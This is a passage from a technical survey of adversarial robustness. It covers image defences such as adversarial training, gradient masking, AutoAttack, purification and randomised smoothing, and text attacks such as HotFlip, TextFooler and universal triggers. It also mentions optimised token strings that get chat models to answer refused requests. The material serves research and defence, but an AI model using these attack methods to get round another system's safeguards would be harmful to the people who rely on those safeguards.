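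Each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The majority vote of the other viewers matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers had to average about 50%, because the two in each pair always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one. One classifier could still have scored much higher than the others, but none did. In a simulation, a classifier that judged pictures as people do would have matched their choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

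A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers avoids this constraint, because Reznik and colleagues had not used them to make the pictures. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the search had selected pictures on which robust classifiers disagreed, which made them unusually hard for such networks.

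Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of its training pictures, and the generated pictures could lie farther than that from any real photograph. People still classified most of the generated pictures consistently, although the training had given the networks no direct guidance on pictures that far away.

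## Making image classifiers robust and testing the claim

The most effective defence known for image classifiers is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as training proceeds. It takes a lot of computation, lowers clean accuracy and gives no formal guarantee, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. Many other defences have appeared to need less computation or to give more robustness. The maintainers of RobustBench count more than 3,000 papers on the subject and say it is still unclear which approaches work and which only lead to overestimates of robustness.

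### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replace each picture's loss with the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on the network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. In practice, the defender repeats three steps for each small batch of training pictures:

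1. Attack the network as it now stands and keep the perturbed pictures.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on those pictures with respect to the weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

The second step treats the perturbed pictures as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions, because the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

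If the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed. But an attack only gives a lower bound on that maximum, so the network may still be vulnerable to perturbations that the training attack missed.

### Training on one-step examples

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner step in 2014. They trained a maxout network on MNIST to minimise the average of the loss on each original digit and the loss on its FGSM version. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

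These figures measure resistance to FGSM only, and Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network failed completely under PGD. They attribute this to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. The perturbation also depends on the correct label, so it can reveal that label to the network, an effect known as label leaking. When the allowed perturbation is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so one-step training can work.

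One-step training takes little compute, so researchers have tried to make it reliable at the usual budget of 8/255. The main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD during training while still doing well on the one-step examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that avoided this failure in only about half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided it and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy, 0.46 percentage points above the strongest previously published fast method. The only method in the comparison that did better used several attack steps and several times as much compute.

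### Training with PGD

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps for each CIFAR-10 training image. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, as does the weight update itself, so one update takes eight pairs of passes instead of one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one.

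The network also has to be larger. To resist an L∞ attack, it must put a whole box around each picture on the correct side of the class boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the pictures alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with PGD, some gave every digit the same label, although the same networks classified digits well after ordinary training. Larger networks reached a lower loss on adversarial examples.

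PGD training protects especially well against adversarial examples transferred from ordinarily trained models. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 86.0% of the PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% on examples made on a separately trained robust copy, and to 50.0% on examples made by running seven-step PGD on the network itself.

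### The loss of clean accuracy

The dog-and-cat classifier described earlier shows why robustness can reduce accuracy. Adversarial training would stop it from using the small signal that an attacker could reverse, so its clean accuracy would fall from 96% to 84%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much accuracy 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench lose compared with ordinary networks. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models tested under the L∞ norm, Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. The robust versions were 7.9 points less accurate on average. For 30 ImageNet models, the difference was 8.5 points. The ordinary networks' accuracies come from papers and public model collections, so other differences in training may explain some of the gap.

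TRADES, a method by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), lets the defender choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts by splitting the errors under attack into two parts. Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified 54.2% of pictures under 20-step PGD. It got 12.7% wrong without any attack, and the attack broke the other 41.5%. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

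The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second penalises any change in the output caused by a perturbation within the budget, whether or not the original output was correct. It measures that change with KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger β gives more weight to stability. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%.

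TRADES won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, and according to Khan and colleagues, the average perturbation needed to fool it was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up. However, Talluri reports that Li and colleagues later found that TRADES can mask its gradients at certain settings of the batch size, learning rate and β, making it appear more robust than it is.

### More data and larger models

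Robustness on training images carries over poorly to new ones. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked a leading CIFAR-10 network on both training and test images. Without an attack, its accuracy was 99.2% on the training set and 93.3% on the test set, a gap of 5.9 percentage points. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 93.4% and 73.9%, a gap of 19.5 points.

More training pictures narrow the gap. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so defenders generate extra ones with diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. Habibi and colleagues report that the largest training run they know of used 300 million different generated pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which describes that run, predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90% however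 much the models and data grow, and concludes that approaching this limit by scale alone is impractical.

For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues increased the network's size from the previous maximum of about 200 million weights to a billion, and the training set from about a million pictures to more than a billion. Most of those pictures came from the web with captions instead of class labels, so the team trained the network to match each perturbed picture to its caption.

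To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on reduced-size images with few attack steps, then trained briefly on full-size images with a stronger attack. In a trial on a smaller network, halving the images' width and height during the first stage cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which made defensive distillation look effective, is the most common reason for a false claim of robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and Mądry and colagues' network kept 47%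 accuracy under attack.

The team found three causes of masking and a way around each.

| What hides the gradient | Example | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| A step whose slope is zero or undefined | Turning each pixel value into a row of on/off digits | Use a smooth substitute for the step when computing the gradient |
| Randomness | Resizing and padding the picture at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
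| A very long computation | Having a generative model redraw the picture | Use a simpler substitute, or search the generator's inputs directly |

The simplest case is a defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, so that 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4. A tiny change to the input has no effect, so the computed gradient is zero. A larger change can still push the value past 0.45, where it becomes 0.5. The attacker therefore runs the network with the real rounding step but computes the gradient as if rounding had left the value unchanged. This gradient is approximate but usually points in a useful direction. Athalye and colleagues call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation.

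When a defence relies on randomness, the attacker uses expectation over transformation, the averaging method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. This method lowered accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 against the defence that randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs.

Several test results suggest gradient masking. If a single-step attack works better than a multi-step one, or a black-box attack works better than a white-box one, the white-box attack is probably following unreliable gradients. Another sign is accuracy above chance when the perturbation budget is large enough to turn every image grey.

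A defence can pass these checks and still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, most of which the designers had already tested with their own adaptive attacks. Designing these attacks takes expert time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri describes, the best language-model agent broke 75% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. The best coding models are now well ahead of the agents tested.

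### AutoAttack and the re-test of published defences

Designers have an incentive to stop looking once their own attack fails, and a poor choice of step size is enough to make PGD fail. AutoAttack has no settings for the evaluator to tune. Its four parts, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them, are:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, accepting any wrong label. APGD starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step size and continues from the best point found.
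2. APGD with a loss based on raw class scores, aimed at one chosen wrong label at a time.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It treats the class boundary as flat near the current picture, moves to it, and pulls the result back towards the original.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

The loss in the second part is the difference of logits ratio. In its simpler, untargeted form it is

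−(Z_y − the highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where Z_y is the raw score of the correct class. Raw scores of 6.0 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 1.0 for frog, with cat correct, give −1.5/5 = −0.3. Multiplying all the scores by 100, roughly what defensive distillation did, gives −150/500, which is still −0.3. The cross-entropy gradient would round to zero, but this loss still gives the attack a direction to follow.

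The developers' 2020 re-test of published defences, mentioned earlier, lowered the reported robust accuracy in all but one case. Khan and colleagues report that, among the 49 defences that did not use randomness, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of TRADES, one of the sounder methods, fell from 56.6% under PGD to 53.1% in the re-test.

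Comparing the results of the four parts can reveal gradient masking. On the networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, FAB and Square Attack did not succeed on any image where APGD had failed, as expected if the gradients were sound.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a designer can tune a defence to it, perhaps without meaning to. The maintainers of RobustBench restrict the kinds of models they accept, partly to exclude defences that defeat standard attacks without being robust, and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defences. They designed the attack for networks on which one part of its loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the search in a poor direction.

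### Purifying pictures with diffusion models

Purification tries to remove the perturbation from a picture before an ordinary classifier processes it. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation but not the objects, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. The defender does not need to retrain the classifier or know the kind of perturbation in advance. Habibi and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 71.29% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks.

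Randomness and a long computation both mask DiffPure's gradients. Computing an exact gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations used approximations. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients through a shortened version of the process and averaged them over random draws. Their PGD attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to around 50%.

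Kassis and colleagues later found that earlier attacks had computed the gradients incorrectly. According to Talluri, the robustness of diffusion purification collapsed when attacks used correct gradients and enough random draws, even when the defender purified each picture several times and took a majority vote. A separate evaluation by Xiao and colleagues confirmed the finding.

The number of runs matters because an attacker can often submit the same picture again. Suppose a purified adversarial example fools the classifier in one run out of ten. A single-run test would usually count the picture as safe. Over 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

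### The best published results

The table lists the most robust model for each RobustBench test in Bunzel's comparison, all from Amini and colleagues. It also includes the ImageNet result of Wang and colleagues, which is not on the leaderboard. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 and are divided into 100 classes. The last column shows the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model in Bunzel's data.

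| Test | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, leaderboard | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, Wang and colleagues | L∞, 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% | 91.0% |

The newest leaderboard entry in Bunzel's data dates from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the estimate of human accuracy under attack mentioned earlier was about 90%, roughly 15 points above the best network, but it came from a very small panel viewing pictures made to attack a different network.

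The budget for ImageNet is half as large, at four brightness levels, and a change that small should reduce people's accuracy only a little. Wang and colleagues' network loses 12.9 percentage points of accuracy, so the attack makes it misclassify about 15% of the photographs it would otherwise classify correctly.

#### How secure the leaderboard records are

Amini and colleagues' method, MeanSparse, adds a step to networks that other teams had already trained. It records the mean and standard deviation of each channel of internal values over the training set, then replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. For example, if the mean is 2.0, the standard deviation is 1.0 and the threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation, 2.2 becomes 2.0 but 2.4 is unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture but can be exploited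 by an attacker. MeanSparse raised the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28% and hardly affected clean accuracy.

Replacing a value with a constant also makes the gradient zero there, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. They checked the effect on a small network, ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the method still raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. An adaptive version of PGD, which favoured perturbations that the method would not block, lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the 51.6% of the network without the method.

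The improvement on the small network therefore looks real. The evidence for the much larger record-holding networks is weaker because it comes only from AutoAttack. Even if the entire improvement disappeared, the CIFAR-10 record would fall by less than two points, since nearly all of the robustness comes from adversarial training. On an ordinarily trained network, the method left accuracy at or near zero for perturbation budgets of 4/255 and above.

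#### A challenge to adversarial training

Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training or purification. Their network is made of coupled oscillators, units that pull their neighbours towards a consistent state. They train it first to predict one altered view of a picture from another, and then to classify. Without the prediction training, the oscillator network reached 64.98%. An ordinary ResNet given the same prediction training had almost no robustness.

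The figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard record. The network starts from a random state, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for random models, which averages gradients. DiffPure's 71.29% came from the same kind of test and did not hold up under later testing. Habibi and colleagues also checked for gradient masking with Square Attack, transferred examples and longer PGD attacks, which makes their result more credible than one from AutoAttack alone. Clean accuracy was lower than for the largest adversarially trained networks. The robustness is also sensitive to the design, since raising the dimension of each oscillator from two to four improved clean accuracy but sharply reduced robust accuracy.

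### Perturbations outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind and size of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack budget passed that value. On CIFAR-10 the decline is more gradual. A ResNet-18 that Amini and colleagues trained at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 81.1% at 1/255, 49.1% at 8/255 and 12.0% at 16/255.

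Training against perturbations in one norm only partly protects a network against perturbations in others. Wang and colleagues trained their large network against L∞ perturbations and also attacked it under two other norms. Its accuracy was 70.4% with an L2 budget of 2 and 46.7% with a budget of 75 in L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Both results were more than 12 points better than those of earlier L∞-trained networks, so scale helped against attacks not used in training.

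A network may do well on average across many attacks and still fail badly under one of them. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that when only the most damaging attack was counted in these tests, accuracy was below random guessing. A real attacker can choose the attack, so worst-case accuracy matters more for security. A network can be trained against several kinds of perturbation at once, but each added attack requires more computation, and an attacker may still use one that the defender left out.

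### Randomised smoothing

Every figure so far depends on which attacks someone tried. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against any attack, though only for small L2 perturbations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. To classify a picture, g makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of each copy, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common label.

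Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the top label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of g. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of the values in a normal distribution lie below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

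The formula comes from comparing two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on the original picture and one on the perturbed picture. Suppose that f labels 90% of the first cloud "cat". A perturbation of length r shifts the whole cloud by r, and some copies cross into regions that f labels differently. The loss is greatest when the boundary of the "cat" region is flat and at right angles to the shift. In that case, the share of "cat" labels falls to

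Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A shift of 0.3 leaves about 75% of the copies labelled "cat". At 0.64 the share reaches 50%, and beyond that another label could win. For any other shape of boundary, the share falls more slowly or not at all, so the certificate holds without any knowledge of the network's weights or design.

Nobody can compute the true share exactly, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and a lower bound that had a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound does not exceed one half, g returns no label. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5.

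More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it hides details and makes the labels less consistent. Defenders therefore train f on noisy pictures, or remove the noise before passing them to f. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model once before classifying it. Diffusion purification alone gives no such guarantee, because it lacks the vote over many noisy copies and the statistical bound.

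Another way to get a guarantee is to limit how much a network can magnify differences between its inputs. Khan and colleagues prove that if the first part of a network magnifies distances near a picture by at most a factor L, and the classifier that follows tolerates changes of size ε, then the whole network tolerates changes of size ε/L. They enforce the limit only at randomly sampled points during training, so their own networks have no such guarantee.

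A smoothing certificate can guarantee that g's label for a picture will stay the same within the radius, even if that label is wrong, such as "dog" for a cat. The certificate applies to g and not to f, so the defender has to run f thousands of times for every picture. It does not cover rotations or visible stickers, which usually change the picture by an L2 distance far beyond the radius.

Its protection against L∞ perturbations is also weak, because small changes to many pixel values add up to a large L2 distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, an L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees protection only against L∞ perturbations of up to 0.64/√3,072, or about 2.9/255. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius guarantees protection only against changes of less than half a brightness level per value.

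## Attacks on text by changing letters, words and tokens

Text is discrete, so every edit swaps, adds or removes at least one whole symbol, and the change is usually visible. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one level in 255, but no letter lies between "a" and "b", so the small steps of FGSM and PGD have no direct equivalent in text.

The usual norms do not suit text either. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) measures a perturbation by edit distance, the smallest number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one text into another. A cap on edit distance limits the size of the change but not its effect on meaning. Changing "not good" to "now good" reverses the meaning with one edit, while changing "film" to "movie" keeps the meaning but takes five. Attacks on text therefore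 need a separate check that the meaning is preserved.

### How a gradient ranks replacements

A neural network first turns each letter, word or token into a list of numbers called an embedding vector. The rest of the computation is smooth, so an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. If the attacker then changes the vector with an FGSM step, the result usually doesn't correspond to any symbol, and Gao and colleagues warn that the nearest real word may be totally unrelated to the original.

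Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient only to rank symbols that exist. If e_a is the vector of the current symbol a, and e_b the vector of a possible replacement b, the swap changes the loss by approximately

(e_b − e_a)·∇L.

Suppose that letters are represented by two-dimensional vectors, that the current letter a lies at (0, 0), and that the loss at (u, v) is 2u + v − u². The gradient at a is then (2, 1).

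| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (0.5, 0.2) | +1.2 | +0.95 |
| c | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| d | (2, −0.5) | +3.5 | −0.5 |

The estimate is good for b and c, which lie close to a. It ranks d first, but d lowers the loss because it is so far from a that the curvature outweighs the slope. An attacker on images could take smaller steps, but an attacker on text has to replace one whole letter with another. The attacker can instead use the estimate to pick the best few candidates, then run the model on each.

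A text of 200 characters in a 70-symbol alphabet has 13,800 possible single-character replacements. Testing each one takes a forward pass, while HotFlip scores them all with one forward and one backward pass. To combine several edits, HotFlip uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising sequences of edits and recomputing the gradient after each new edit.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that reads news articles letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. The network was 91.7% accurate on unchanged articles from AG News, a standard collection, and the attack succeeded 98.16% of the time. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the network label an article about Soweto "Sci/Tech" instead of "World", with 95% confidence. The attack could only create strings outside the network's vocabulary, so that it would not turn one real word into another. The changes had little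 effect on human readers. The median accuracy of crowd workers was 87.49% on clean articles and 85.71% on altered ones.

A network that takes letters as input builds its representation of each word from the spelling, so one wrong letter can change that representation a lot. Changing "local" to "loral" made "moral" and "coral" the closest words in the network's internal representation.

### Misspellings

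DeepWordBug, an attack by Gao and colleagues, needs only the model's output scores. Many classifiers of the time used a fixed dictionary of whole words and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" vector. Changing one letter could therefore make a classifier treat a word as unknown, even though people could still read the word.

DeepWordBug first ranks the words by how much they affect the model's score. For each word, it calculates the difference between the score for the text up to and including that word and the score for the text that stops just before it. It does the same for the text from that word to the end and the text that starts just after it, then adds the two differences. It then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter in the highest-ranked words until it has used up the edit budget, which is its only safeguard against changing the text's meaning.

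With a budget of 30 edits, the attack cut the accuracy of a word-level network on AG News from 90.5% to 24.8%. Editing randomly chosen words only lowered it to 89.3%, so nearly all of the drop came from the way the attack ranked words. The budget is large for this dataset, since 30 one-letter edits can misspell almost three quarters of the words in an average article, which has about 41.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, get by with fewer edits because they test several for each word. Their attack ranks words by gradient or, without the weights, by how far the model's confidence falls when it deletes the word. It then tries five changes to each important word:

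- adding a space
- deleting a letter
- swapping two letters
- replacing a character with a similar-looking one or a neighbour on the keyboard
- substituting a related word

The attack keeps the change that most lowers confidence in the correct class. To check the meaning, it compares the altered text with the original using a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector. The attack stops without succeeding if their similarity drops to 0.8 or below, where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

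On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, TextBugger attacked a network that classified 90.7% of unaltered reviews correctly. It fooled the network 86.7% of the time and changed 6.9% of the words. Applying FGSM to the word vectors and then choosing the nearest real words succeeded only 31.5% of the time. Human readers correctly classified 94.9% of TextBugger's altered texts.

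### Synonyms

HotFlip can also replace whole words, but this is much more likely to change the meaning of the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to be close to the old one in vector space and to be the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words such as "the". Under these rules, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, which was 2% of the correctly classified film-review sentences. Later attacks reached far higher success rates by replacing more words and applying looser checks.

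*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known attack on text. It requires the target model's confidence scores but not its weights.

1. Delete each word in turn and rank the words by how far the score of the correct class falls. Skip function words.
2. For the top word, collect the 50 nearest words in a vector space built to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
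3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech or that make a sentence encoder rate the whole text as too different.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, use the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise use the one that lowers confidence most, and go on to the next word.

The main target was BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapted to many classification tasks. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in an average review. The attack needed 1,134 queries per review. TextFooler also made a smaller network classify a negative film review as positive by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully".

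These examples transferred less well than adversarial images often do. Reviews that fooled BERT still left two other networks with 84% to 85% accuracy.

A fixed list of synonyms doesn't account for the sentence around a word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a second copy of BERT to generate replacements that fit the context. It ranks words for replacement by hiding each one and measuring how much the correct class's score falls. It leaves the original word visible when generating replacements, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Words that fit the same context can also be opposites, so the attack removes known antonyms in sentiment tasks. It cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, with 454 queries per review.

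### Trigger phrases

A universal trigger, like a universal perturbation for images, works on many inputs: it is a single phrase that causes errors in most texts an attacker adds it to. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, search for a phrase to put in front of the unchanged text. They start with "the the the", compute the gradient for a batch of texts, and use the HotFlip estimate to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement at each position. They then run the model on the best candidates and repeat with new batches. A list of banned words stops the search from choosing openly positive or negative words.

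For a sentiment classifier, the search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive film reviews lowered accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

Another experiment used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Putting "nobody" before the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on the pairs where it follows from 90.88% to 0.50%, although Wallace and colleagues had made the trigger using two other models. The trigger worked because "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, which makes it a non-robust feature that an attacker can easily add. This trigger is a weaker adversarial example than the sentiment trigger, because a reader might also think that "nobody" changes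 what the sentence claims.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can easily detect ungrammatical triggers. Such rules may not remain effective, since *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports successful triggers that look natural to people. Researchers have since used optimised strings of tokens to make chat models answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse.

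### The dispute over meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that many attacks reported as successful change the meaning of the text, so a person might not give the original answer either. For example, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a classifier that changes its answer from positive to negative after this edit has made no obvious mistake.

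Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below the 4 that means "agree". In half of the cases, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. The team then raised the similarity thresholds until people agreed on average, added the grammar checker to the attack, and ran it again on BERT. The table shows how often each version succeeded.

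| Data | Original checks | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI, more varied sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Loose checks also distort comparisons between attacks. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than that of an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both, the earlier attack succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

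Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four methods do not preserve meaning. They showed people single replacements with a few words of context. For TextFooler, only 24% of the replacements scored above "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues count a text as valid only if every replacement in it is valid, and they treat the replacements as independent, so a text with three TextFooler replacements would be valid in 0.24³, or 1.4%, of cases.

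This standard is stricter than the definition of an adversarial example requires, since a review can contain an ill-chosen synonym and still be plainly negative. Jin and colleagues had found that people gave altered film-review sentences the same label as the originals 92% of the time, though the test used only 100 sentences and two judges.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label original texts and texts altered by nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. Accuracy was 55.4%, hardly better than guessing, for two attacks that use a language model to propose the words. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, which was not significantly different from the originals. Most of TextFooler's examples therefore keep their original label for human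 readers, as the definition of an adversarial example requires, even if they read badly.

Many of the altered texts read badly. Across the nine attacks, people identified 60.3% of them as written by a computer. How much this matters depends on the attacker's purpose. An awkward phishing email may fail to fool its victim even if it gets past a filter. Morris and colleagues give the opposite example of someone distributing pirated documents, whose readers know that the text has been altered and do not mind.

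The stricter attack still succeeded on 5% to 15% of texts, so BERT is vulnerable, but measuring robust accuracy with the original checks makes it look much less robust than it is.

### Large language models

Current language models split an unfamiliar word into several tokens instead of replacing it with an "unknown" token, so a misspelling no longer erases the word, but it still changes the tokens the model receives. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families with typing errors based on the keyboard layouts of different languages. Both small and large models did noticeably worse, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help.

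The evidence on whether larger models are more robust is mixed. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which errors as slight as "libarary" for "library" significantly reduced the performance of small and large models, though larger ones were somewhat more resilient. The test of 18 models used typing errors that imitated those of ordinary users and were not chosen to mislead a particular model. Its results show that the models are sensitive to spelling, but they do not measure robust accuracy, which an attacker could push lower by choosing the worst errors. Results for open models from 2025 are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

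Researchers have applied older attacks to new targets. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used DeepWordBug and TextFooler against language models that review scientific papers. People who knew a paper had been attacked found 96% of DeepWordBug's misspellings, but TextFooler's synonyms were harder to find. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), attackers have used HotFlip to write passages that search systems rank highly. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applies HotFlip to GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 and compares its edits with random replacements at the same positions. This comparison separates the effect of the attacker's choice of token from the effect of damaging the text in general.

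### Defences against visible edits

The simplest defence is to correct the spelling before the model reads the text. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a detector for replaced words, says spell-checkers can easily filter misspellings and treats word substitution as the main practical threat. A spell-checker can still pick the wrong correction. "Loral" is one letter away from "local", "moral", "coral" and "floral", so the checker has to choose between them from the context. It also cannot reverse a synonym substitution, because the new word is spelled correctly.

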